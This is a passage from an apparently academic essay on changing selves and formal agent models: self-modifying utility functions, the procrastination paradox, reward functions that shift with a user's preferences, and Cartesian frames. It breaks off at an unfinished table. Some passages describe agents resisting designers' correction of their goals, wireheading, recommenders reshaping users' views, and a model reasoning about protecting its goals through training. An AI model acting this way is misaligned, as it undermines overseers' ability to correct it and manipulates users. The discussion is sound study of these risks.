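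A better test is to ask people how much they will change and then wait to see how much they do. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students predicted less change than they later reported, by 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than their earlier answers showed, by 0.51 standard deviations, which suggests that the 2013 study was not simply comparing predictions with exaggerated memories.

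Most of the prediction error came from students who got worse. On one personality measure, scored from 0 to 100, about half the students in the first group rose by an average of 13 points and the other half fell by 12. Those who rose had predicted a rise of 8, and those who fell had predicted a rise of 4. Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because a student who doesn't know which half she will be in ought to predict almost no change. The students were clearly wrong about the direction, since as a group they expected to improve by nearly 6 points and their average hardly moved.

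Some of the measured change may also be noise. Someone who rates herself 60 one day and 65 another hasn't necessarily changed, but the calculation treats the difference as change. Molouki and colleagues found their general pattern with every measure except the longer of two personality questionnaires. That questionnaire also gave more stable results when people took it twice in two weeks. This is consistent with noise inflating the apparent error, though a single exception can't prove it.

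The same difficulties affect a dispute about life satisfaction, in which both sides used one long-running American survey. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reported that the satisfaction of 3,909 people changed, on average, by about 0.15 points more than they had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) counted individuals and found that 36 per cent had predicted too little change, 38 per cent had been accurate and 26 per cent had predicted too much. Both results can be true, because a large minority who are wrong in one direction can shift the average even though the typical person in the survey did not underestimate the change.

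### How people draw the boundary

None of these studies tests whether people give authority to a later self's tastes. The closest is the gift certificate experiment, in which people were more willing to wait if they could choose the shop later. They apparently wanted the gift to suit their later tastes, but they had no reason to object to those tastes. To test this, researchers would need to find people like Fernando, who knows he will want to spend his pension on something he now considers less important, and see whether they let their later selves decide.

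People who feel that their later self is someone else won't necessarily neglect that self. Bryan and Hershfield (2012) based an appeal to save for retirement on the principle that people care about others and enjoy helping them. Someone could accept this appeal and save a good deal for retirement while still regarding their retired self as another person.

People consider more than the number of shared features when they judge whether someone is the same person. Urminsky and Bartels think people use a notion of "personal continuity", which is neither strict identity nor mere similarity. Molouki and colleagues cite research by Newman, Bloom and Knobe in which people associated improvements in others, but not declines, with the person's "true self". Two friends could therefore agree on exactly how Ana has changed but disagree about whether she is the same person, because only one of them approves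 of her new values.

Experiments can show where people draw the boundary between their present and future selves, but not where they should draw it. Reading a short passage about graduation made students less patient within minutes, although their memories, plans and characters presumably changed little. So on Parfit's view, their connectedness to their future selves had hardly changed. Sidgwick could accept all these findings and still reply that people who care less about a distant self are making a mistake.

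If Whiting is right that caring about a later self strengthens the connection to that self, reading a passage that makes people feel less connected to their later selves might eventually weaken the actual connection too. Researchers could measure how often this happens. But measuring patience cannot show that shared plans make two selves one agent, so they would still need an argument for that claim.

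## Agents that can change their own goals

Psychologists can study how people regard their future selves without defining what an agent is, but a mathematical model needs a definition. In some models, artificial agents can rewrite their own goals, which is close to what Ana does when she emigrates.

### One policy for a whole life

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, start from the standard model, in which an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the history is the record of everything that has passed between them. The agent's policy is fixed and gives an action for every possible history. Its utility function, u, scores each step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor, γ, makes later steps count for less. The value of taking action a after history h is

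Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ × V(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the environment responds, V(h′) is the value of following the policy from then on, and E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs.

An agent can learn in this model without changing its policy. Suppose a delivery robot tries two routes and from then on takes whichever was faster. It behaves differently on Friday than on Monday, but it has followed the same rule all week. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning, a common method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is. They don't count these revisions as policy changes, because a single function from histories to actions describes the program's behavior throughout.

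The same reasoning would make Ana one unchanging agent, since the policy "go abroad, and once there, remain" covers her whole life. She could even be given an unchanging utility function, because every policy is the best one under some utility function, such as one that scores each step 1 if the action agrees with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. But that function would describe only what Ana does, not what she wants at either time.

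### Actions that pick the next agent

Everitt and colleagues represent a change of goals by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other picks the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. If the agent picks a new utility function, it then does whatever is best by that function. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

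Whether the agent has a reason to type the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three rules:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_now)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_now)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_next)]

The label "now" marks the utility function u and policy π that the agent has when it chooses an action, and "next" marks the ones that action selects. V(h′, π) is the value of h′ if the agent follows π from then on. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every future step by its present goals and doesn't foresee that its later actions will follow a different policy. A realistic agent also uses its present goals but foresees the change in policy.

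Ana's scores are for whole lives rather than single steps, but the rules apply to her in the same way.

| | How she rates her options today | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Remain 9, stay at home 6, return 5 | Goes and remains |
| Ignorant | Return 8, stay at home 6, remain 4 | Goes expecting to return, then remains |
| Realistic | Stay at home 6, remain 4 | Stays at home |

The realistic Ana leaves out the return she wouldn't make, as a sophisticated chooser would, while the ignorant Ana behaves like a naive chooser. The hedonistic Ana would also take the drug that makes people love staring at a wall, because she would score that life at 20.

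### When an agent keeps its goals

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each rule. They assume that an agent can make any change to itself at any time, and that its action specifies the change exactly. They also assume that the agent's utilities and the environment's responses depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on how it has modified itself.

For a hedonistic agent, the best policy is to adopt a utility function that always returns 1. Every later step then gets the highest possible score whatever happens, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The chess player no longer has any reason to play well. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and it might be hard to stop.

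An ignorant agent expects to keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself, so it has no reason to seek out changes to itself or to avoid ones that would ruin its later performance. For instance, an ignorant Mars rover might damage its own computer by driving into a rock.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Everitt and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the agent adopted a policy that would choose worse after some observation, that would have a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and keeping the old policy, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. The agent therefore wouldn't have been choosing optimally.

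Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too. The theorems show that this argument depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of changing itself and judging them by its present goals.

This doesn't show that Ana ought to judge her future by her present values. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological" because they measure an agent's performance by its original utility function. The realistic Ana does worst when judged by the values Ana would have abroad.

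Ana also doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem about realistic agents. The proof assumes that the agent can take the same action in the world while keeping its old policy, but emigrating changes Ana's values whether or not she wants it to. If she could keep her values, she would emigrate, return, and get the life she scores at 8. If staying home were worth only 3 to her today, she would emigrate even without being able to keep her values, because remaining abroad is worth 4. Once there, she would remain, although returning is worth 8 by her original values. A realistic agent can therefore knowingly become one that chooses badly by its original goals, if the alternatives are worse.

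Parfit's hitchhiker breaks a different assumption, because the driver responds to what kind of person the hitchhiker is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a test for whether a goal gives an agent a reason to change that goal. The test caps the value of each future in which the goal has changed at what the value would be if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had such a reason. Suppose the hitchhiker wouldn't pay the driver, but he finds a pill in the desert that would make him glad to. By his present goals, taking the pill raises his expected value from 50 to 940.5. With the cap, both options are worth 50. Because the cap removes the pill's advantage, his present goals do give him a reason to change them.

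Even when an agent preserves its goals, the result may be bad. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they intend the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning. Verbeek's Mark, the eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent, would likewise make his tastes permanent if he were a realistic agent and could do so.

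### When the environment computes the next agent

Everitt and colleagues' agent gets whichever successor it picks, but Ana has less control over who she becomes abroad. Her position is more like that of the agents Orseau and Ring describe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

They begin by moving the agent's program and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines which policy it actually gets. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, as the physical world does for any real computer or brain. The model no longer needs separate actions and observations. It has only a series of states of the agent, π₁, π₂ and so on, with the value

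V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every state πₜ the agent might have next. The term ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state, given all the earlier ones, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The best agent is the first state π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

Suppose Ana leaves with a firm plan to return, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will keep to it once she has lived abroad. If u contains her present values, leaving is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4, and staying is worth 6. If u contains the values she would have abroad, leaving is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, and staying is worth 3. The model accounts well for her lack of control, but which option comes out better depends entirely on which of these sets of values u contains.

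Whoever sets up the problem supplies u before the first step. u is part of the definition of value, and Orseau and Ring note that the best agent may not represent it at all. But because u takes the whole series of states as its input, it could score each year of Ana's life by whatever she values that year. A fixed u can therefore account for changing values if the person who defines it chooses to include them.

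In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a utility function that judges what happens at one time from the perspective of people at another, to prevent an AI system from corrupting the source of its own rewards. Such a function could score Ana's life in ten years by her values today, or her life today by her values in ten years, and its designer would have to choose between them explicitly.

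Orseau and Ring's model also lets the boundary between agent and environment move. They imagine an agent as a pattern of cells on a grid, where simple rules determine which cells are on at each step. Part of the pattern is its "heart", and u is 1 for as long as the heart survives. The agent may drift away from the cells where it started, and stray patterns from elsewhere may destroy it. But u could instead count the cells that are on across the whole grid. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary may blur or disappear soon after the first step. The later states then describe only whatever part of the world u scores.

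The model can therefore represent an agent whose boundary shifts, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is where it is. Orseau and Ring ask "Who is the agent?" and suggest that the answer might involve the first program, the utility function u or the weights on different times. If the agent is the first program, it could soon be gone, and if it is whatever u scores, the self being optimised for may have nothing in common with the program the designers chose.

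### Trusting a later self

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to affect. They write that to an agent like Emmy, the future self "is just another part of the environment". On this view, keeping her own goals is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them.

Emmy may be unable to rely on her future self even if her goals never change. If she could start with every hypothesis about the world and revise her beliefs by Conditionalization, her actions on Monday and Tuesday wouldn't work against each other. But she is smaller than the world, so she can't hold all those hypotheses in her mind and has to learn in less orderly ways. She also can't predict everything a wiser future self will do. For example, someone driving to a new city plans the route but trusts herself to work out the details on the way.

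Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this kind of trust is hard to formalise. Their agent has a default action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. They give it a simple task:

1. The agent's only goal is to press a button at some time. It doesn't care when.
2. At each step it can press the button, which is its default, or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program.
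3. It considers doing nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that it can wait because it will press the button later.
4. It trusts its own later proofs, so it concludes that it will press the button eventually.
5. It therefore does nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Present bias can't explain it, because the agent wants the same thing at every step and loses nothing by waiting. The agent trusts its later self too much, which is the opposite of Dean's problem.

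The example fails if delay makes the outcome worse, since doing nothing is then no longer as good as pressing the button now. But the underlying problem is more general. Before the agent can hand over to a successor, it has to show that the successor will choose well. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof, so the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

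If an agent trusts whatever its future self proves, and both use the same system of logic, the agent is assuming that this system never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A system that includes this assumption about itself is therefore inconsistent and can prove anything, including that it is safe to wait. A system without the assumption avoids this problem, but the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

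Fallenstein and Soares discuss some partial solutions. An agent can trust a successor that uses a slightly weaker formal system, but each rewrite weakens the system further, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. A more promising approach uses an endless series of systems, each of which can show that the next is reliable about a limited class of statements, such as that the agent will never destroy the world. The agent can then rewrite itself any number of times, though it can no longer trust its successor about everything.

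### Recent work on successors

*Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join Demski's research, explains that in work on this problem the earlier and later agents are usually the same agent at different times. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes an "agent-moment", which makes a single decision, from an "agent-over-time", which is a collection of moments that "we group together into a single identity". One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity.

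Agents that reason with probabilities rather than proofs avoid the Löbian obstacle. Some of these agents are updateless, meaning they choose a whole policy at once. If only outward behaviour affects how well such an agent does, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it.

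Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because nobody can plan a whole life in a single calculation. They then consider agents that choose one action at a time. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green. It may therefore choose red both times, and it would benefit from changing how it makes decisions.

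They can rule this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good by itself. But they admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a bold assumption, not because of how it reasons. According to *understanding trust project update*, Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust*, also makes the model more realistic. It drops the separate class of self-modifying actions and allows that any action might disrupt the agent's thinking.

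By Demski and colleagues' definition, today's Ana doesn't trust the woman abroad, because she would change the woman's plans if she could. But the definition also applies to separate agents, and Demski's group wants to use it to study when people can trust AI systems. So whether the two Anas trust each other doesn't show whether they are one agent or two.

Other researchers have lowered their standards of proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers AI systems that improve themselves. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so the paper proposes only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines similar limits and includes a result in which an agent keeps the same goals but does worse on the true objective because it is improving a proxy score. Keeping the same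 goals is therefore not enough to ensure that a later agent serves the earlier one's purpose.

Some evidence suggests that existing AI systems reason about their successors. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally wrote, unprompted, that training might reinforce its current behaviour and make similar behaviour more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. This resembles a realistic agent's foresight, though a few written arguments aren't enough to establish that the model has a stable utility function. In these examples, the model appeared to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that the same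 reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals.

### The five questions

Three of these models answer the questions about Ana's decision as follows.

| | Everitt and colleagues (realistic agent) | Orseau and Ring | Fallenstein and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The agent at the present step | Whoever picks the first program | The agent at the present step |
| Who carries the choice out? | The policy it picks | Whatever the environment turns the agent into | A successor, often with the same program |
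| Who lives with the result? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Whose preferences score it? | The present agent's | Those of whoever supplies u | The present agent's, which its successors share |
| What decides whether these are one agent? | The modeller | Left open | The modeller |

The third answer would seem strange to someone paying into a pension, but these utility functions score histories, series of states or the pressing of a button, so a later self's welfare counts only if someone writes it into the function. The hedonistic agent seems closer to caring about its later self, since it uses that self's scores, but it will change that self into whatever is easiest to please.

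The models also make no use of the fact that an agent's successor is itself. Suppose Ana were deciding whether to send a colleague abroad instead of going herself. If she scored the three outcomes at 6, 8 and 4 as before, and expected the colleague to remain, the realistic formula would again favor keeping the colleague at home. If it matters to Ana that she will be the woman abroad, her scores must already include that.

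## Decision models in which the reward function changes

In the models of self-modification, an agent's own actions change its goals. People's wants can also change because of what someone else does, sometimes while trying to help. In a model that Carroll and colleagues designed for this situation, a person scores an AI system's decisions, but those decisions can change how the person scores.

### Adding the person to the model

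Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has four parts:

1. A set of states, s, that the world can be in.
2. A set of actions, a.
3. A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and the action.
4. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, H, called the horizon.

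A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process also tracks the person's "cognitive state", θ, at each step. This state includes anything that affects how she scores a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule covers s and θ together, so one action can change both the world and the person.

A person can also score steps at which she would be in a different cognitive state. Today's Ana does this when she gives a 4 to staying abroad, where she would have different values. Each step therefore has several scores, and the model has no rule for which one counts.

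This makes no difference if a single policy is best by every reward function that can arise. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". Ana's problem is ambiguous because her present values favour going and returning, while her later values favour going and staying.

### Why a system might change someone

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and otherwise he goes back to his usual self.

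| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob's usual self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would want the system always to show them.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each step when it happens. If it always leaves him alone, it gets 10 per step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 at the first step and +100 at every step after that.

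| Horizon | Always leave him alone | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His objection counts only once, because after the first step he no longer objects.

Adding the scores makes sense only if both Bobs use the same scale, which is also a problem for Pettigrew's weighted averages. One could object that if the change were really so bad for Bob, his usual self would have scored it lower than −100. He would have to score it below −800 to prevent it over ten steps, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on responding to each other without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

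They also prove a more general result about changes that can't be undone. Suppose the system could get a higher long-run average score per step by changing the person than by any policy that leaves her as she is. Then a system that adds up scores in this way will change her if its horizon is long enough, however much she dislikes the change beforehand.

The system may even act against wishes that never change. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She always prefers to be left alone, and leaving her alone for ten steps would earn the system 50. But it can earn 185 by influencing her at every step except the last, because she scores both options higher once influenced.

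A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can make other kinds of influence worse. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately but reduce readers' trust in the website later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use them, while one with a longer horizon may not.

### The writer's curse

The system could instead score everything by the values Bob had at the start. It would then not try to change him if he started as his usual self. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and if he stopped believing the theories, it would try to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

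A person's initial values may favour a life that changes those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every further step of that life at −10. An assistant that serves his initial values will make him a poet and keep encouraging him to write, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

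Scoring by initial values still allows a system to change people, but the system doesn't take into account whether they will be content afterwards.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Some of them depend on what would have happened without the system. A policy counts as influencing a person if it makes her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

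In the table, R(t, θ) is the score a person in state θ gives step t. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

| Objective | Formula or rule | Idea | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θₜ) | Whoever lives through a step should score it | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
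| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ₀) | A system that ignores later values has no reason to change them | Causes lock-in and the writer's curse |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(t, θ), averaged over the states the person might have been in at t without the system | Her values should develop as they would have anyway | Can't help her improve on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence her | Influence is ruled out altogether | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
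| Myopic reward | R(t, θₜ) for the present step only | A system that can't see ahead can't plan to change anyone | Uses misleading headlines, and can't plan for good ends either |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ_p), where θ_p is one chosen state | One set of values is the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No reward function scores the result below inaction, and no other policy that meets this condition is better by one and as good by all | Nobody should be worse off because the system exists | Often allows only inaction |

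Carroll and colleagues argue that designers already use objectives like these, usually without saying so. A video recommender that learns from clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles final reward because people judge an answer after it has affected them. The model may therefore learn to flatter them. These analogies are loose and depend on details such as what counts as a step.

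### An assistant for Ana

Suppose an assistant arranges Ana's life. It can do nothing, in which case she stays at home, or it can arrange a permanent move or a temporary one. If the move is temporary, it can make sure she returns even if she no longer wants to.

| | Stay at home | Go and return | Go and remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 6 | 8 | 4 | Go and return |
| Final reward | 6 | 5 | 9 | Go and remain |
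| Real-time reward | 6 | about 5 | about 9 | Go and remain |

Real-time reward gives nearly the same scores as final reward because, if Ana goes, most of her life comes after her values change.

ParetoUD has two conditions. The first, "unambiguous desirability", requires the result to score at least as high as inaction on every reward function that can arise. Inaction here means staying at home. Going and returning passes because it scores higher than staying on both her present values (8 to 6) and her later ones (5 to 3). Going and remaining fails because it scores lower than staying on her present values (4 to 6). Staying passes automatically because it is compared with itself.

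The second condition, Pareto efficiency, rules out staying, because going and returning also passes the first condition and is better than staying under both sets of values. If the assistant has to pick one of the three lives outright, ParetoUD selects going and returning.

Inaction always satisfies the first condition of ParetoUD, but it doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD as a whole. *Constructive Alignment* is therefore wrong to criticise ParetoUD for always allowing inaction. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample like Ana's, in which Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either career would think staying undecided the worst outcome. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore encourage one of the two careers.

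If Ana's assistant may choose at random, ParetoUD no longer gives a single answer. A coin toss between returning and remaining is worth 6 by her present values and 7 by her later ones, so it is no worse than staying by either set of values. The assistant could give remaining any probability up to one half. Raising that probability makes the result better by her later values and worse by her present ones, and ParetoUD doesn't determine which probability to use.

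The answer also depends on what counts as inaction. If Ana's employer had already arranged her permanent transfer, she would remain abroad unless the assistant intervened. Both alternatives are worse than remaining abroad by her later values, so ParetoUD would allow only going and remaining, even though her values and options are the same as before.

The first condition resembles a test for government nudges in Pettigrew's (2023) *Nudging for changing selves*. According to Carroll and colleagues, he accepts a nudge if people approve of it both before and after it changes them. But he wants them to give some weight to the values of their other selves when they judge it. If both Anas weighted the two sets of values equally, both would score emigrating for good at 6.5. They would score staying at 4.5, or at 6 if they left out values that Ana never comes to hold, as Pettigrew's weighted averages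 do. Either way, a nudge to emigrate for good would pass his test but fail the first condition of ParetoUD.

### Why a fuller description doesn't settle it

An ordinary Markov decision process may seem able to handle all this if its states include the person's cognitive state, since a single reward function could then take account of what she wants at each moment.

Carroll and colleagues explain that recording a person's change of values in the state doesn't determine whether to score that state by the old values or the new ones. In Ana's case, one state would be "abroad for good, with new values", and the reward function would need a number for it. The designer could enter 9, which scores that life by the values Ana has while living it, as real-time reward does, or 4, which scores it by the values she started with.

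They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any rule for scoring whole histories, but the designer must choose the rule first. The state has to include everything that has happened so far, and the system gets all its reward at the end.

The numbers may not contain enough information to make that choice. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exercise gives her energy, and she then scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same. Someone might want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the other system to influence Bob, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

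A defender of such rules could say that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the two cases different, perhaps that conspiracy theories mislead Bob and exercise is good for Diana. That would work for these two cases, but a system that deals with every part of someone's life would meet many such cases, and its designers couldn't describe them all in advance.

### Limits on influence

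Later work also looks at which changes a system should follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants' moral judgements became more predictable over several sessions and relied on fewer features of each case. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or begun to ignore some of the information. A designer would probably want a system to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but would need to know what caused the change to tell them apart.

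*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how a system may change people. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and treats beliefs separately. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while meeting five constraints:

1. It mustn't create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
2. At the end, she mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
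3. Its influence mustn't move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline.
4. It mustn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second and third constraints can conflict. Suppose we measure Ana's dissatisfaction by how far her life falls short of the best one available, using the values she ends up with. The shortfall is 2 if she stays, 4 if she goes and returns, and 0 if she goes and remains. A strict version of the second constraint therefore allows only going and remaining. Her values change if she goes, so a strict version of the third constraint, with staying as the baseline, allows only staying.

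A designer would have to relax at least one of these constraints, and the framework does not specify the limits or the baseline for comparison. For educational software, for example, the right baseline might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that deciding which changes are improvements requires a moral judgement.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study how assistants could slow down changes in people's values across a whole society. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. In their own model, V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in present conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence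 of other people, the rules are

M_next = M + λ(V − M)

V_next = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V)

The assistant gradually learns her values, at rate λ. She adapts to her conditions at rate w, but the assistant pulls her back towards its estimate of her values with strength α. Because that estimate is always somewhat out of date, the assistant slows her adaptation whenever conditions keep changing in one direction.

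Suppose w and λ are both 0.1 and E moves by 0.01 at every step. The user's values end up trailing E by 0.1 if the assistant has no influence on her, and by 0.5 if α is 0.4. She may not notice, because people in this model trust an assistant according to how well it matches their own values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt how strongly they hold to their picture of the user.

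That conclusion depends on the assumption that E represents the values that would serve people best. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim and note that resisting social change may sometimes be morally necessary. If society were changing for the worse, an assistant that held its user back might be helping her.

### The five questions

In the model by Carroll and colleagues, an AI system both makes the choices and carries them out. They point out that such a system can commit to a plan where people often can't, provided the person can't switch it off. Ana's assistant could therefore choose the round trip, which a sophisticated Ana had to rule out because she didn't trust her later self to return. The model assumes that the chooser and the person who changes are different agents.

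The person lives with the result. In the model, that result can be evaluated using her preferences from any time, and the eight objectives differ in which of those preferences they use.

The model doesn't specify what makes successive cognitive states one agent. Each θ stands for a way of scoring steps, and the transition rule gives the probability that one θ will follow another. Carroll and colleagues assume that every θ belongs to the same person, but the equations would be the same if the first belonged to one person and the second to a stranger. They suggest learning the reward functions by combining feedback from different people who are in the same cognitive state, and they think the model could also describe a society whose collective preferences change.

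## Models that identify an agent by its choices

To use Carroll and colleagues' model, a modeller must already know who the agents are. Two other frameworks assume less. In Cartesian frames, the modeller lists what someone could choose and can then redraw the line between agent and environment. An investigator using a causal test for agents changes the effects of decisions, sees which decisions change in response, and infers how many agents there are.

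### A table of possible choices

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set of possible worlds. A frame has three parts:

C = (A, E, ·)

1. A is the set of possible agents, meaning the ways the agent could act.
2. E is the set of possible environments, meaning the ways everything else could be.
3. The operation · gives the world, a · e, that results when possible agent a meets possible environment e.

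A frame can be written as a table with a row for each possible agent, a column for each possible environment and a world in every cell. The agent freely picks a row. Two identical rows count as one, because choosing between them makes no difference. The same goes for columns.

Many tables can describe the same worlds. If a football team is the agent, each row is something the whole team could do. If one player is the agent, the columns include her teammates' choices as well as the other team's.

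Garrabrant shows how such a table changes over time, using an example in which two people write a three-digit binary number. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe writes the second, and Yosef writes the third. Each can see the digits already written. The table below treats Yosef as the agent.

| Yosef | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
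| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copies Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverses Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copies Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverses Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Each row is a policy for the whole process. An agent controls something if one policy guarantees it and another rules it out, whatever the environment does. Yosef controls the first and third digits, but not the second.

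The definition of observing is stricter than one might expect. An agent observes whether something is true if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches one of them when it is true and the other when it is false. By this definition, Yosef doesn't observe Zoe's digit, even though he can use it when he chooses the last digit. He would need, for instance, a row that begins with 0 if Zoe writes 0 and with 1 if she writes 1, but he has to write his first digit before she writes hers.

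### When a past choice joins the environment

To describe Yosef after he has written the first digit, Garrabrant "externalises" that digit, which means moving the choice of it from the agent to the environment.

1. Sort the eight rows by first digit, which gives two groups of four.
2. Let the new agent pick one row from each group. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do this, so there are now 16 possible agents.
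3. Let the environment pick the group as well as Zoe's policy, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns.
4. Merge the columns that have become identical. Only the first two digits now matter, so four columns remain.

Four of the sixteen rows look like this.

| Yosef's third digit | Number begins 00 | Begins 01 | Begins 10 | Begins 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
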